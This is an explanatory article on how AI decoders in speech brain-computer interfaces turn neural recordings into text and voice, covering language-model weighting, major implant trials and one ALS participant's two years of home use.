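# Whose intentions an AI decoder serves inside a brain-computer interface

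## How a decoder turns brain activity into words and movements

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into text, speech or control of a device. Universities and companies develop BCIs mainly for people with paralysis, including those who can no longer speak clearly because of a stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. A machine-learning model, the decoder, estimates from the recordings what the user is trying to say or do, because electrodes don't pick up finished sentences or movements. The decoder also uses other information, such as how common a phrase is in English, where a cursor is probably heading, and settings that an engineer fixed in advance.

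In 2023 a 45-year-old man with ALS, known as T15, joined BrainGate2, a clinical trial of implanted electrodes. Surgeons placed four small electrode arrays in the part of his brain that controls speech movements. When he tries to speak, words appear on a monitor, and afterwards he marks how accurate they were. One of his sentences came out as "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". T15 marked it "mostly correct", a label he used when at least roughly two thirds of the words were right. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) printed the sentence with his permission in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*. The sentence is grammatical and the researchers had no independent record of what he meant, so only T15 could know which words were wrong.

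### Attempted speech and inner speech

T15's system is a speech neuroprosthesis, a BCI that turns speech-related brain activity into text or a synthetic voice. It decodes attempted speech, in which the user tries to move the mouth, tongue and larynx to speak, even when little or nothing moves. At first T15 produced sound as he tried. Later, because it took less effort, he switched to moving his face silently, which also counts as attempted speech.

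Inner speech means words said silently in the mind with no attempt to move. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, recorded inner and attempted speech from four people with electrodes in motor cortex, the strip of brain that drives movement. For a given word, inner speech produced a similar but weaker pattern of activity than attempted speech. They also found a separate difference in activity that tracked whether the person was trying to move. Neither "inner speech" nor "attempted speech" covers communicative intent, the intention that a message reach someone else.

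### From electrodes to phonemes

Each of T15's arrays has 64 electrodes that reach 1.5 millimetres into the cortex, where a tip can pick up the electrical spikes of one or a few neurons. Other systems lay electrodes on the surface of the brain. These cover a larger area but record the summed activity of many cells, chiefly as fast rhythms between 70 and 150 cycles per second. Scalp sensors (electroencephalography, or EEG) require no surgery, but their signal is blurred and easily disturbed. A decoder with a weaker recording has to get more of the sentence from other sources. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026), in their review *From Neurons to Conversation*, call the decoding of open-ended text from EEG disputed, since the language model or memorised material may account for part of the apparent success.

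The raw voltage is too detailed to use directly. T15's system samples it 30,000 times a second on each of 256 electrodes and reduces it to two numbers per electrode every 20 milliseconds, or 512 in all. The first number for each electrode is a count of sharp dips in the voltage, which are probably nearby neurons firing. The second is the signal's power in the frequency band where such firing shows up.

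A neural network takes in this stream and, every 80 milliseconds, outputs a probability for each of 39 English phonemes, the distinct sounds that make up words. It also outputs probabilities for silence and for a "blank" that adds no new sound.

Training such a network is difficult because nobody can tell exactly when a person who can't speak intelligibly is attempting each sound. The researchers know only the sentence, usually because they asked the user to try to say one shown on a screen. The training method, connectionist temporal classification, handles the unknown timing by adding up the probability of every possible timing that would yield the right sequence of sounds.

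Willett, Kunz and colleagues (2023) found in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* that the network tended to confuse phonemes that speakers articulate in similar ways. Vowels differ mainly in how high the tongue sits and whether it bunches towards the front or the back of the mouth. Vowels with similar tongue positions, such as those in "leave" and "live", also had similar neural activity in the recordings.

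### From phonemes to a sentence

The next stage uses a language model, which estimates how likely different word sequences are. The first one in the chain is usually simple. It has a vocabulary of about 125,000 words and estimates how likely each word is given the two words before it. Software searches for dictionary words that could fit the phoneme probabilities, drops poor partial sentences as it goes, and produces a ranked list of candidate sentences. Willett and colleagues show that the language model can recover the right word even where the network got a phoneme wrong.

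A larger language model then rescores the list, judging each sentence as a whole. Cinà (2026) analyzed this stage in *Jev Matches 7B Language Models for Speech-Neuroprosthesis Rescoring*, using public recordings from T15. Each list held 100 candidates, and 89% of the lists included the sentence T15 had tried to say. For the other 11%, even a perfect rescorer could not have produced the right sentence, because it can only choose from the list.

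The final score blends the decoder's score with the rescorer's. With Jev, a commercial model that runs on its provider's servers, the blend that made the fewest errors in tuning gave the rescorer 90% of the weight. Cinà also gave the same choice to ordinary open language models, telling them that exactly one candidate was what the person meant but asking for "the most fluent, natural English sentence" rather than the intended one. Cinà asked Jev for the most fluent sentence too, and acknowledges that this could favour fluency over correctness. When the true sentence and the most fluent one differed, Jev picked the true one more often, though Cinà tested only one wording of the prompt.

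The selected sentence appears on the screen and, if the user wants, is read aloud by a speech synthesiser. Engineers trained T15's synthesiser to match his voice from before ALS, so it also says any wrong words in his voice.

Some researchers want to merge these stages. *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding* (2025) describes a network that feeds processed brain signals straight into a language model, which writes the sentence. The merged system takes about 0.95 seconds a sentence, compared with 0.24 for the separate stages, and makes more errors. It would also be harder to inspect, because it has no separate language score that an engineer could turn down.

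### The weight on the language model

The separate chain combines its two sources of information by a simple rule. For each candidate sentence w, it computes

log P(signals | w) + a · log P(w)

and prints the sentence with the highest total. The first term measures how well the brain signals fit the sentence. The second is the prior: how probable the system holds the sentence to be before it looks at the signals. The number a is the weight on the language model.

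The rule comes from speech recognition, and *Brain-to-text*, an early study of decoding spoken phrases from the surface of the brain, derives it from Bayes' rule. The probability of a sentence w given the signals equals P(signals | w) times P(w), divided by the probability of the signals. The divisor is the same for every candidate sentence, so it can be dropped without changing the ranking. Taking logarithms turns the remaining product into a sum. Bayes' rule corresponds to a language model weight of a = 1, while a = 0 would ignore the language model.

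In an invented example, a user attempts the sentence "I want to leave here". The signals fit "leave" three times as well as "live". Based on its training text, the language model assigns "I want to live here" eight times the probability of "I want to leave here". The language model's factor in favor of "live" is then 8 raised to the power a.

| Weight a | Score for "leave" | Score for "live" | Printed word |
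|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | leave |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.83 | leave, narrowly |
| 1 | 3 | 8 | live (8/11, or 73%) |
| 2 | 3 | 64 | live (64/67, or 96%) |

The switch comes at a weight of about 0.53. The user's brain activity is identical in every row, but the printed sentence reverses its meaning because of a number the user never sees. A garbled sentence would prompt a carer to ask again, but "I want to live here" is a plausible answer to a question about a care home, so the error doesn't look like one. *Brain Recording, Mind-Reading, and Neurotechnology* warns that other people may take wrongly decoded speech as the user's own, even where the user has some way of retracting it. Autocomplete pressure is the pull of a language model toward likely wording and away from what the user meant.

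Real systems usually put the weight on the signals instead, which is equivalent because halving the signal score ranks the candidates exactly as doubling the language score would. *ALIGN* (2026), a study of how decoders hold up from one recording day to the next, lists signal weights of 0.8 for T12, the participant in Willett and colleagues' trial, and 0.5 for T15. Cinà gives 0.3 as the published figure for T15. These weights correspond to a = 1.25, 2 and about 3.3, all above the value of 1 that follows from Bayes' rule. At 3.3, the signals would have to favour "leave" by about a thousand to one to beat an 8 to 1 preference for "live".

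A high language weight partly corrects for overconfidence in the phoneme network. The network scores successive time steps as if they were independent, so it tends to count overlapping evidence more than once, and its odds can be more extreme than the evidence justifies. A real network might well give odds of thousands to one where the invented example has 3 to 1, so a = 3.3 does not mean that language counts three times as much as the brain.

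Engineers find the weight by trial. In one part of the study, Cinà tried 17 values for the signal weight, together with a range of rescoring weights, on 419 sentences and kept the pair with the lowest word error rate, which is the number of words wrongly substituted, inserted or dropped, divided by the number of words intended. In a five-word sentence, "live" for "leave" counts as one wrong word in five, and so does "we" for "I". A weight tuned this way suits the average sentence in the tuning set, and a rare but important sentence counts no more than any other. With Jev as rescorer, the best weight on the simple language model fell to a = 0.5. Cinà interprets this as a sign that Jev was now judging what sounds like English. If so, the pressure toward likely English remained but came from a later stage of decoding.

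The vocabulary is a stricter prior than any weight, because a word missing from the dictionary has a probability of zero and cannot appear, however clear the signal. Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024) give certain proper nouns as the typical case in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*. Their participant could spell such words letter by letter.

Ethicists have argued over this arrangement for some years. *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech* treats the language model as shaping the output in ways the user can't control. *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* compares the language model to autocorrect and accepts that it can shift a message toward the statistics of its training text, but asks critics to judge it against what decoders can currently do without it. That seems fair, because setting a to zero would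 recover "leave" in the example but cause errors in many other sentences where the phonemes alone point to the wrong word.

### Cursor and arm control

T15 also moves a computer cursor, using the same electrodes. Every 10 milliseconds, a second neural network converts the power of the signals into a direction and speed for the cursor. A third decoder estimates whether he is trying to click, and the system clicks only if "click" has been the more likely answer for a large enough share of a 70-millisecond window.

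This chain has no language model, but it still relies on assumptions. To train the cursor decoder, Card and colleagues showed T15 targets on a screen and labelled his intended movement at each moment as a straight line from the cursor to the target. When the cursor touched the target, they labelled his intention as holding still. They inferred these intentions from the task rather than measuring them, and trained the decoder on those inferences. T15 also selects on-screen buttons by looking at them, and the software shifts his gaze point toward the centre of nearby buttons. This works rather like a prior in speech decoding, because it makes likely targets easier to hit and the spaces between them harder.

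The two chains differ in what T15 can adjust. He can raise or lower the cursor's speed and the click's sensitivity from an on-screen menu. The other menu features that Card and colleagues list include a profanity filter he can switch off and a privacy mode that stops the system from saving data, but not a setting for the weight on the language model.

For a robotic arm, the designer must also decide how much of the movement to decode. *Brain-machine interface to control a prosthetic arm with monkey ECoGs* separates low-level quantities, such as joint speeds, wrist position and grip force, from the phase of the action (waiting, reaching, grasping or resting). A decoder that estimates only the phase leaves the arm's path to other software. This is called shared control, because the user's signal and an automatic system jointly determine the output. *The ethical significance of user-control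 in AI-driven speech-BCIs* uses the same term for speech systems with predictive language models.

### Levels of intention

Whether a decoder got the user's intention right depends on which intention is meant. Take the person who tries to say "I want to leave here". At the level of movement, they intend to raise the tongue toward the front of the mouth. They also intend a particular word and a message, a request to go, and may have a further goal, perhaps to get away from a noisy ward for an hour. Philosophers have long drawn such distinctions. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* summarises one influential model, which separates distal, proximal and motor intentions, from the most abstract idea of an action down to its physical control. Thinnes-Elker, Iljina and colleagues (2012) suggested in *Intention Concepts and Brain-Machine Interfacing* that brain studies of intention may disagree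 partly because they investigate different kinds.

A decoder can capture one level of a user's intention and miss another. If T15's system decodes every word of a sarcastic remark correctly but speaks it in a flat voice, the message is lost. Khajehnejad and colleagues point out that word error rate does not measure this kind of failure, and that decoding conversational goals remains largely unexplored. A system that guesses the goal can fail in the opposite way. It might arrange the hour away from the ward, but in words the user did not choose. Text on a screen does not show which level the system aimed at. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, note that it may be a word-for-word transcript, a reconstruction of the meaning, or a pick from a list of candidates.

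A user can also keep the same goal but stop thinking about the movement behind it. Researchers first told T15 to imagine moving a mouse with his right hand. Over time, he reported, he stopped thinking about his hand and moved the cursor by "intuition". *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum* discusses a worse possibility, in which the decoder acts on imagined movement that matches neither what the user planned nor what they meant at that moment.

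### Four questions for each case

Several parties influence a BCI's output. The user supplies the signal. The people whose writing trained the language model influence which words it treats as likely; the simple model in *ALIGN* was trained on OpenWebText2, a large collection of web text. The laboratory or company that makes the system chooses the vocabulary, the weight, the rescorer and its instructions, and decides what data to keep. If the rescorer runs on another firm's servers, as Jev does, the user's decoded speech passes through them. Carers connect T15's equipment each day, and for about the first nine months after his operation he could use it only when a researcher was there to set it up.

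Paradromics, a company that makes an implant of this kind, writes in *Give ‘Em Something to Talk About* that "the user is in control of what gets decoded when". The company means that the user can see whether the decoder is on, switch it on or off, and decide whether it decodes inner speech. These controls are useful, but they don't determine whether the decoder outputs "leave" or "live".

Four questions apply to every system that follows, whether it produces speech, moves a cursor or drafts a reply. When the user's intention is unclear, does the decoder guess, offer alternatives or stay silent? How strong is the autocomplete pressure or, in movement systems, the pull toward a likely target? Which of the maker's interests shaped the design, including its interest in the recordings? What override does the user have, meaning any way to start, stop, correct or cancel what the decoder does? *Toward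 Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a review, warns that users risk losing agency when a model's priors dominate their intent, unless they have explicit controls for starting and stopping, for confirming a sentence, and for vetoing it.

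## Speech implant trials, and how much of their accuracy comes from language models

Before T15's operation, only his care partner could understand him, and they communicated at about seven words a minute, according to The Star's *Text-to-speech brain implant restores ALS patient's voice* (2024). English conversation averages roughly 160 words a minute. Speech implants have closed part of that gap since 2021. Researchers and companies report their progress mainly as words per minute and word error rate, but neither figure shows how much the decoder got from the brain and how much the language model filled in.

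### The main trials

In 2021, David Moses and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) reported the first implant to decode words from someone with speech paralysis. They laid a sheet of electrodes on the brain of a man paralysed by a brainstem stroke, and their decoder chose among 50 words.

Two groups reported speech implants with much larger vocabularies in August 2023. At Stanford, Willett and colleagues worked with Pat Bennett, who has ALS and is known in their trial as T12. She began twice-weekly training sessions about a month after surgery and reached 62 words a minute after four months (Stanford Medicine, 2023). At UCSF, Sean Metzger and colleagues worked with Ann, who had lost her speech to a stroke, and an on-screen avatar voiced her words. UC Davis published results from Casey Harrell, known as T15, in 2024. The companies Paradromics and Neuralink announced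 their first speech results in the autumn of 2026.

| Trial | Participant | Electrodes | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Word error rate | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSF, 2021 | Man, brainstem stroke | 128 on the surface | 50 | 15 | 25.6% | Copied |
| Stanford, 2023 | Pat Bennett (T12), ALS | 256 in the cortex | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% | Copied |
| UCSF, 2023 | Ann, stroke | 253 on the surface | 1,024 | 78 | 25% | Copied |
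| UC Davis, 2024 | Casey Harrell (T15), ALS | 256 in the cortex | 125,000 | 32 | 2.5% | Copied |
| Paradromics, September 2026 | Woman in her 60s, motor neuron disease | Hundreds, in the cortex | Not published | Not published | Not published | Freely chosen |
| Neuralink, October 2026 | One person with ALS | Flexible threads in the cortex | 125,000 | 75 | 5.8% | Not stated |

Ann's speed and error rate come from Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. An earlier article in the magazine, *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts*, puts her device's potential vocabulary at 30,000 words, but *Brain2Speech-Net* (Chandra, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives 1,024 as the vocabulary behind the 25% figure. Harrell's speed comes from *A Lost Voice Regained*.

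All four university error rates come from copying tasks, because researchers have no record of the intended words in free conversation. Harrell also spent more than 248 hours in self-paced conversation during the 2024 study (Brown University, *Brain-computer interface allows man with ALS to ‘speak’ again*, 2024), and he has continued to use the system at home. Yang and colleagues do not pool error rates from different studies because the participants, tasks and test conditions differ too much.

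Even with that caution, the table shows a large drop in errors. At 62 words a minute and 23.8% error, Bennett's decoder produced about 15 wrong words every minute. Harrell's produced fewer than one, at half the speed. If errors were independent, the chance of getting every word right in a ten-word sentence would be about 6% at an error rate of 25%, 55% at Neuralink's 5.8%, and 78% at Harrell's 2.5%. Real errors cluster, so the share of error-free sentences is probably somewhat higher in each case.

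Paradromics (2026) published no speed or error rate. Its first participant still has some speech, which her husband can often understand. She chose her own words, answered open questions and talked with her grandchildren by phone. The company printed two of her sentences, "Okay, I have a lot to say" and a 20-word message to future volunteers, and reported that both came out exactly as she intended. A system that got 5.8% of words wrong at random would get all 27 words right about one time in five, and Paradromics chose which sentences to print. Both sentences are also ordinary English, where a language model helps most.

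Neuralink's figures come from one participant's first week with the implant in a study called VOICE. The company posted them on 28 October 2026, and the study's lead investigator, Nader Pouratian, presented them at a conference on ALS. The Chinese technology site IT之家 points out in *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) that Neuralink has not published a full paper, described the test task or given separate results for text and voice. 江流川 (2026), in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, asks whether 75 words a minute was a peak or an average and whether the researchers had set the sentences in advance, both of which affect how good the result looks. Harrell's decoder had an error rate of 9.8% in his second session, on a vocabulary of the same size and with less than two hours of training data in total. That rate fell to 2.5% as the data accumulated. An error rate of 5.8% in the first week is a strong start if Neuralink's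 participant was copying sentences. It would be stronger still if the participant was speaking freely, but the researchers would then have to explain how they established the intended words.

### The language model's share

Moses and colleagues tested their decoder with and without a language model. The median word error rate was 60.5% without one and 25.6% with one, so the language model removed more than half of the errors, even though the decoder had only 50 words to choose from.

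Bennett's results allow a similar comparison, because Willett and colleagues reported errors in phonemes as well as in words. They tested her with sentences from a 50-word vocabulary and from a 125,000-word vocabulary. The phoneme network did slightly better in the second test, getting 19.7% of the sounds wrong compared with 21.4% in the first, yet the word error rate rose from 9.1% to 23.8%. A few correct sounds are usually enough to identify one word out of 50, but many words in the larger vocabulary differ by a single sound.

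Even with the large vocabulary, the dictionary and language model correct many of the network's errors. If the network gets each phoneme right 80% of the time, independently, it will get all four phonemes of a four-phoneme word right about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). A system that wrote down the sounds it detected without correction would therefore get nearly 60% of such words wrong. Bennett's decoder got fewer than 24% of its words wrong. This estimate is rough, since phonemes vary in difficulty and words in length, but it agrees with the measurement by Moses and colleagues that the language stage removes more than half the errors.

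The Stanford group later released Bennett's recordings as the Brain-to-Text benchmark, a public competition to decode the same sentences. When the first round closed in June 2024, the three leading teams had each trained several decoders and used a large language model, fine-tuned for the task, to merge their outputs into one sentence. Attempts to replace the phoneme network with newer kinds of neural network had not helped much by then.

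Li and colleagues, one of the leading teams, reported a phoneme error rate of 15.34%, against 16.62% for the best earlier system, and a word error rate of 5.77%, against 8.93%. These are relative reductions of about 8% and 35%. Chandra and colleagues, citing an earlier analysis, write that much of the benchmark's improvement came from language modelling rather than from better extraction of the neural signal. That seems right, but merging several separately trained decoders also averages out some noise in the reading of the brain, because the decoders make partly different mistakes. The improvement credited to the fine-tuned language model includes both effects.

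Adding a larger language model to a system that already has a smaller one improves accuracy less than adding the smaller one did. Chandra and colleagues decoded Bennett's recordings with a 125,000-word dictionary and a model that predicts each word from the four before it, and got 19.7% of words wrong. Using a much larger language model to choose among the top 100 sentences reduced the error rate to 17.2%. The dictionary and the simple model had already provided most of the gain in accuracy.

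These comparisons don't give a single percentage for the language model's share of the accuracy, and there probably isn't one. The language model alone has no information about what Bennett wants to say, and without it the phoneme network produces text that is hard to read. The figures do show that two systems with similar word error rates can rely on brain signals to very different degrees. A maker could lower its word error rate by improving the electrodes or by strengthening the language model, and that rate alone would not show which it had done. Publishing the phoneme error rate as well would help, but Neuralink has announced only its word error rate.

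### What a low error rate on ordinary sentences hides

If one word in forty in a test set is a proper name, a decoder can get every name wrong and still have an error rate of 2.5%. Names may matter most to the user, because a carer who reads the wrong name could phone the wrong person.

The choice of test sentences can also hide the problem. Willett and colleagues took most of Bennett's prompts from Switchboard, a collection of transcribed American telephone conversations. Chandra and colleagues trained their simple language model on Switchboard text too. The prompts are good examples of everyday talk, but a language model will do better on sentences like those it learned from than on a prescription, a poem or an argument about a football club.

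Jokes tend to depend on an unlikely word, and the language model's prior makes unlikely words harder to decode. Puns are harder still when both meanings sound the same. "The baker needs the dough" and "the baker kneads the dough" contain the same phonemes, so the brain signals give the decoder no reason to prefer either spelling, and the language model alone determines which one appears on the screen. The text loses one of the two meanings, but the pun survives if the synthesiser reads the sentence aloud, because the listener hears the sounds without seeing a spelling.

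Most swear words will appear in the training data of a simple language model built from web text. But many large language models are trained further to write politely, and a rescorer of that kind could rank a swear word below a milder word that sounds similar. Harrell can switch off his system's profanity filter, but that only stops words from being removed after decoding and doesn't help if the rescorer never selects them. Average error rates can't be used to detect this problem because the prompts seldom include swearing.

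A language model's corrections can change the meaning of a sentence in dialect while still producing fluent text. In African American English, "she be working" means that she works regularly, while "she working" means that she is working now. A model trained mostly on standard written English will rate "she's working" as far more likely than either, so it may replace either one with it. Pronunciation matters too, because the dictionary lists each word with the sounds its compilers expected, and a speaker with a different accent may attempt other sounds.

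Speech implant trials often exclude a second language from the start. ClinicalTrialsFinder's *VOICE* lists the ability to communicate in English as an eligibility requirement for Neuralink's study. If a bilingual participant used a Spanish word mid-sentence, the decoder would output the nearest English one, unless its makers had added Spanish to the dictionary. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes the field as dominated by English, with only initial decoding studies in Mandarin. In Mandarin and Cantonese, the pitch of a syllable helps to determine which word it is, so a decoder that captured only consonants and vowels would be unable to tell some words apart, and the language model would have to guess between them.

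Finkelstein argues in *Breaking the Silence with Direct-Speech Brain Computer Interfaces* that language models are a poor fit for people who already use communication aids, because no large collection of their language exists to train on. She cites a 2022 study in which Klein and colleagues asked people whose neurological diseases impair communication what they thought of language models in BCIs. The respondents liked the idea of a personalised model but feared that it might block "familiar phrases or idiosyncratic word choices" and make it harder to speak differently to different people.

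Finkelstein also warns that decoders trained mainly on people without disabilities may misread the brain activity of people who have them. That risk is smaller in the trials described here, because each team trained its phoneme network largely on the participant's own recordings. The language model, however, is trained on other people's words. Training it on the user's past messages would help with names and favourite phrases, but would also bias new sentences toward what the user has said before. For example, someone who had been polite to a nurse for a year might find it harder to get the decoder to produce a rude remark to her.

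### Voices made without a dictionary

The UC Davis team has also built a system that turns brain activity into speech without producing text first. Maitreyee Wairagkar and colleagues published it in 2025, using the electrodes Harrell already had. Every 10 milliseconds, a neural network uses his recent brain activity to predict the pitch and other properties of the next sliver of sound, and a vocoder program turns those properties into audio. Harrell hears the voice as he tries to speak, about 25 milliseconds behind his brain activity. According to Neurotech Reports, the researchers compare their earlier text system to text messaging, because the listener has to wait.

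Training such a network requires an example of the sound that should go with each moment of brain activity, but Harrell could no longer speak intelligibly. So the team used text-to-speech software to generate audio of each sentence he attempted, then stretched it syllable by syllable to match the timing of his neural signals. The network learned to produce this audio from the signals.

Because the system outputs sound, it needs no list of permitted words. Harrell could say made-up words and words the network had not met in training, as well as interjections such as "hmm" and "aah", which a text decoder usually drops. He could turn a statement into a question or stress one word in a sentence, and additional decoders detected these attempts correctly more than 90% of the time. He also sang short melodies with three pitches. His control over intonation was coarse, however. When the system detected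 a question, it raised the pitch of the voice along a contour the engineers had set in advance, so Harrell did not shape the intonation himself.

The drawback is lower intelligibility. Wairagkar and colleagues played the synthetic speech to people who didn't know him. Listeners had a median score of 100% when they matched each recording to one of six written sentences. When they had to write down what they heard, they got a median of 43.75% of the words wrong, compared with 96.43% for his unaided speech. The synthesiser therefore took him from almost unintelligible to being understood for a little over half the words.

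Listener tests depend heavily on what the listeners have to choose from. The review of intracranial speech BCIs describes a 2019 study in which Anumanchipalli and colleagues synthesised speech from the brain activity of people who could still talk. For one participant, listeners got 31% of words wrong when choosing from a list of 25 and 53% wrong when choosing from a list of 50. The list acts as a prior, so shortening it makes any voice seem clearer. Open transcription, without a list, is therefore a better guide to how well a stranger would understand the voice in conversation.

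For the same man with the same electrodes, the text decoder got 2.5% of words wrong and the voice synthesiser 43.75%. The synthesiser has no language model, but that explains only part of the difference. The text system can use the end of a sentence to correct its beginning, while the synthesiser must produce each sound immediately. Listeners also make different mistakes from a program that prints text. Even so, the size of the gap suggests why most teams have kept the language model.

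The synthesiser has no dictionary or language model, but it was trained on Harrell's attempts at English sentences, so it may have learned which sounds tend to follow which. A decoder can learn a strong prior this way without a separate language model. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports that in 2020 Joseph Makin and colleagues achieved an error rate of about 3% with no external language model. They tested the network on new readings of the same 50 sentences they had trained it on, so it could succeed by recognising which of the 50 was being read. Harrell's ability to say invented words is good evidence that his synthesiser isn't just recognising sentences from its training.

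The UCSF group took a different approach with Ann. In 2025, Kaylo Littlejohn and colleagues published a streaming version of her system, which starts producing speech within about a second of her attempt. The earlier version waited for the end of the sentence and took about eight seconds. As Ann silently attempts to speak, the decoder predicts the next short units of sound every 80 milliseconds, and a synthesiser turns them into a voice modelled on recordings from before her stroke. A member of the team explained in Popular Science's *Brain implant helps woman with paralysis speak with her own voice again* that the signals come after the person has decided what to say and how to move the muscles of the vocal tract.

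This system does contain a language prior. Its architecture, a recurrent neural network transducer, combines two predictions at each step. One is based on the latest brain activity. The other comes from the prediction network, which estimates the next unit from the units already produced and would favour some sequences over others even if the electrodes recorded nothing. The network learned these preferences from sentences that used 1,024 words. They restrict the output less than a dictionary would, and Ann could produce words outside the training set, which the team tested with the code words that pilots use for letters, such as "Alpha" and "Bravo".

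She reached about 47 words a minute with general sentences and 91 with a set of 50 stock phrases. When listeners wrote down what they heard from the 2023 version of her voice, they got more than half the words wrong for general sentences and fewer than one in ten wrong for the stock phrases. The stock phrases are useful for asking for water or a blanket, but whoever chose them has already decided what the user can say.

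Chandra and colleagues made a closer comparison of speech with and without a dictionary by running several methods on Bennett's recordings. They scored each synthetic voice by having Whisper, a speech recognition program, transcribe it. Speech made by first decoding text had a word error rate of 22.9%, or 20.6% with the larger language model added. Their own system, which converts brain activity to sound without decoding text first, had an error rate of 47.2%. Twenty listeners rated its intelligibility at 3.34 out of 5. It generated a second of speech in about half a second, while the text-based methods needed more than 1.8 seconds and would have fallen further behind with every sentence.

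They also tried the method that the UCSF group had used for Ann's avatar in 2023. On Bennett's data it had a word error rate of 105%, which is possible because inserted words count as errors. They had under six hours of one person's recordings, so the result shows how the method performed with little data and is weak evidence of how Ann's own voice sounded.

The 47.2% still includes some help from a language prior. The system got 37.3% of phonemes wrong, which by the earlier arithmetic should leave about 85% of four-phoneme words with at least one wrong sound. Whisper recognised far more words than the remaining 15% because it has learned which words are likely in English sentences. Human listeners also correct errors this way, and a husband or care partner does it better than a stranger. Removing the language model from the decoder moves part of the guessing to the listener, who at least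 knows something about the speaker and what they were just discussing.

More data might narrow the gap. When Chandra and colleagues tested their system on sentences from its training data, its error rate was 6.8%, close to the text-based method's 5.9%. It had learned the link between brain activity and speech but could not reliably apply it to new sentences. In November 2026 the UC Davis team announced progress on its own synthesiser, covered in The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026). According to the article's AI-generated summary, word intelligibility was 94% after a reanalysis, but experts still want real-time tests. If that figure holds up in live conversation with unfamiliar listeners, the synthesiser will have recovered most of the intelligibility lost by doing without a dictionary. The same team has given a voice to a second participant,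 a 58-year-old trained singer known as T21 who had gradually lost hers to ALS, and she used it to sing a musical scale.

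## Casey Harrell's two years with a speech implant at home

Most of what researchers know about speech implants comes from sessions in which participants copy sentences from a screen. Casey Harrell has done many of these sessions, but since the spring of 2024 he has mainly used his implant to talk. On day 281 after his operation, a change to the trial's terms let his carers start the system without a researcher, and he used it on 364 of the next 397 days. By day 678 he had used it for more than 3,800 hours and produced 183,060 sentences, nearly two million words, at an average of 56 words a minute. Card and colleagues know of no earlier speech implant that anyone used independently at home.

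Harrell and Card describe an ordinary day in *Living life through a brain-computer interface*. In the morning, Harrell's wife starts the computers beside his desk, cleans the skin around the two metal sockets on his head and plugs in the cables. He calibrates the system for about five minutes, then works through emails, text messages and video meetings. He kept a full-time job during the study and now consults part time. When his seven-year-old daughter comes home from school, he reads to her, helps with problems and plays Wordle with the family. Before the implant, he couldn't keep up with a conversation. He now finds his routine "a little boring" and takes that as a good sign.

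Harrell wrote his share of that article with the implant and also uses it to communicate with the research team. Nearly all his testimony about the decoder has therefore passed through the decoder, though he had time to correct its output.

### From attempted speech to a finished sentence

Software continuously analyses Harrell's brain activity and starts printing words when the pattern looks like attempted speech, so he doesn't press anything to begin. The words appear with a delay of about a fifth of a second. He ends the sentence by looking at a "Done" button, or the software ends it after six seconds without speech, so a long pause to find a word can cut a sentence in two.

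The system then processes the whole recording again. A larger version of the simple language model produces the 100 most likely sentences, and a large language model called OPT 6.7b rescores them, so the wording on the screen can change after Harrell stops speaking. With the newest decoder, this step takes a median of 1.8 seconds, and about five seconds for sentences of 20 words or more. *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface* (Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that runs entirely on local computers, so no outside company receives his words at this stage.

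Since day 361 the large language model has also received Harrell's recent sentences, which help it choose the candidate that best fits the conversation. The prior in the scoring rule is now the probability of a sentence given what he has just said, rather than its probability in general. If he had just complained that nobody on the ward answers the bell, the language model's 8 to 1 odds for "I want to live here" over "I want to leave here" might fall to even. Brain signals that favour "leave" by 3 to 1 would then lead the decoder to choose "I want to leave here".

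Context can also cause errors. It makes a sudden change of subject harder to decode, and the language model uses a wrongly decoded sentence as evidence about the next one. The context consists only of Harrell's own decoded sentences, so the model doesn't have the question he is answering. The software also shows recent sentences on the screen to help other people follow the topic.

Once the sentence is final, Harrell can have it read aloud or typed into his own computer, or he can open a correction screen. He then rates it, usually by looking at one of four buttons.

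### The ratings

Card and colleagues published examples of each rating with his permission.

| Rating | How Harrell applies it | Decoded text |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Every word right, down to "cat" versus "cats" | "can you turn on the air conditioning i am getting hot" |
| One word wrong | A single error | "thank you and i will have this later" |
| Mostly correct | At least two thirds of the words right | "very decision because you will see so many jokes" |
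| Incorrect | Fewer than two thirds right | "we were to understand or figure out in that moment" |

Over the whole period, 53.3% of sentences were correct as first printed, 12.9% were correct after Harrell edited them, and 26.1% were mostly correct. The remaining 7.7%, about 14,000 sentences, were incorrect. The totals have no separate category for "one word wrong", so those sentences are presumably counted as "mostly correct".

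A listener could not have judged how accurate these sentences were by how natural they sound. "Thank you and I will have this later" is good English but contains an error. "We were to understand or figure out in that moment" is a little stiff, but most people would accept it from someone speaking through a machine, and more than a third of it is wrong. Another sentence with one wrong word includes "the computer is taking that attention and turning it into words". Harrell probably attempted "intention", which shares most of its sounds with "attention".

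Like word error rate, the ratings count wrong words, so "live" for "leave" would presumably be rated the same as a harmless one-word error. The "mostly correct" sentences were more accurate than the threshold for that rating suggests. When the researchers asked Harrell how he chose between ratings, he estimated that most of the sentences over ten words in this group had 85% to 95% of their words right.

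Harrell also told Card and colleagues to look at sentences of about three words or fewer, because the decoder works much better with more context. He was talking about sentences that fail completely, and he thought most of these came from "my obsession about trying to get the exact right word". The researchers found that the chance of a perfect result falls as utterances get longer, as simple arithmetic would predict. If each word has a 94% chance of being right, a three-word sentence comes out perfect 83% of the time and a ten-word sentence 54% of the time.

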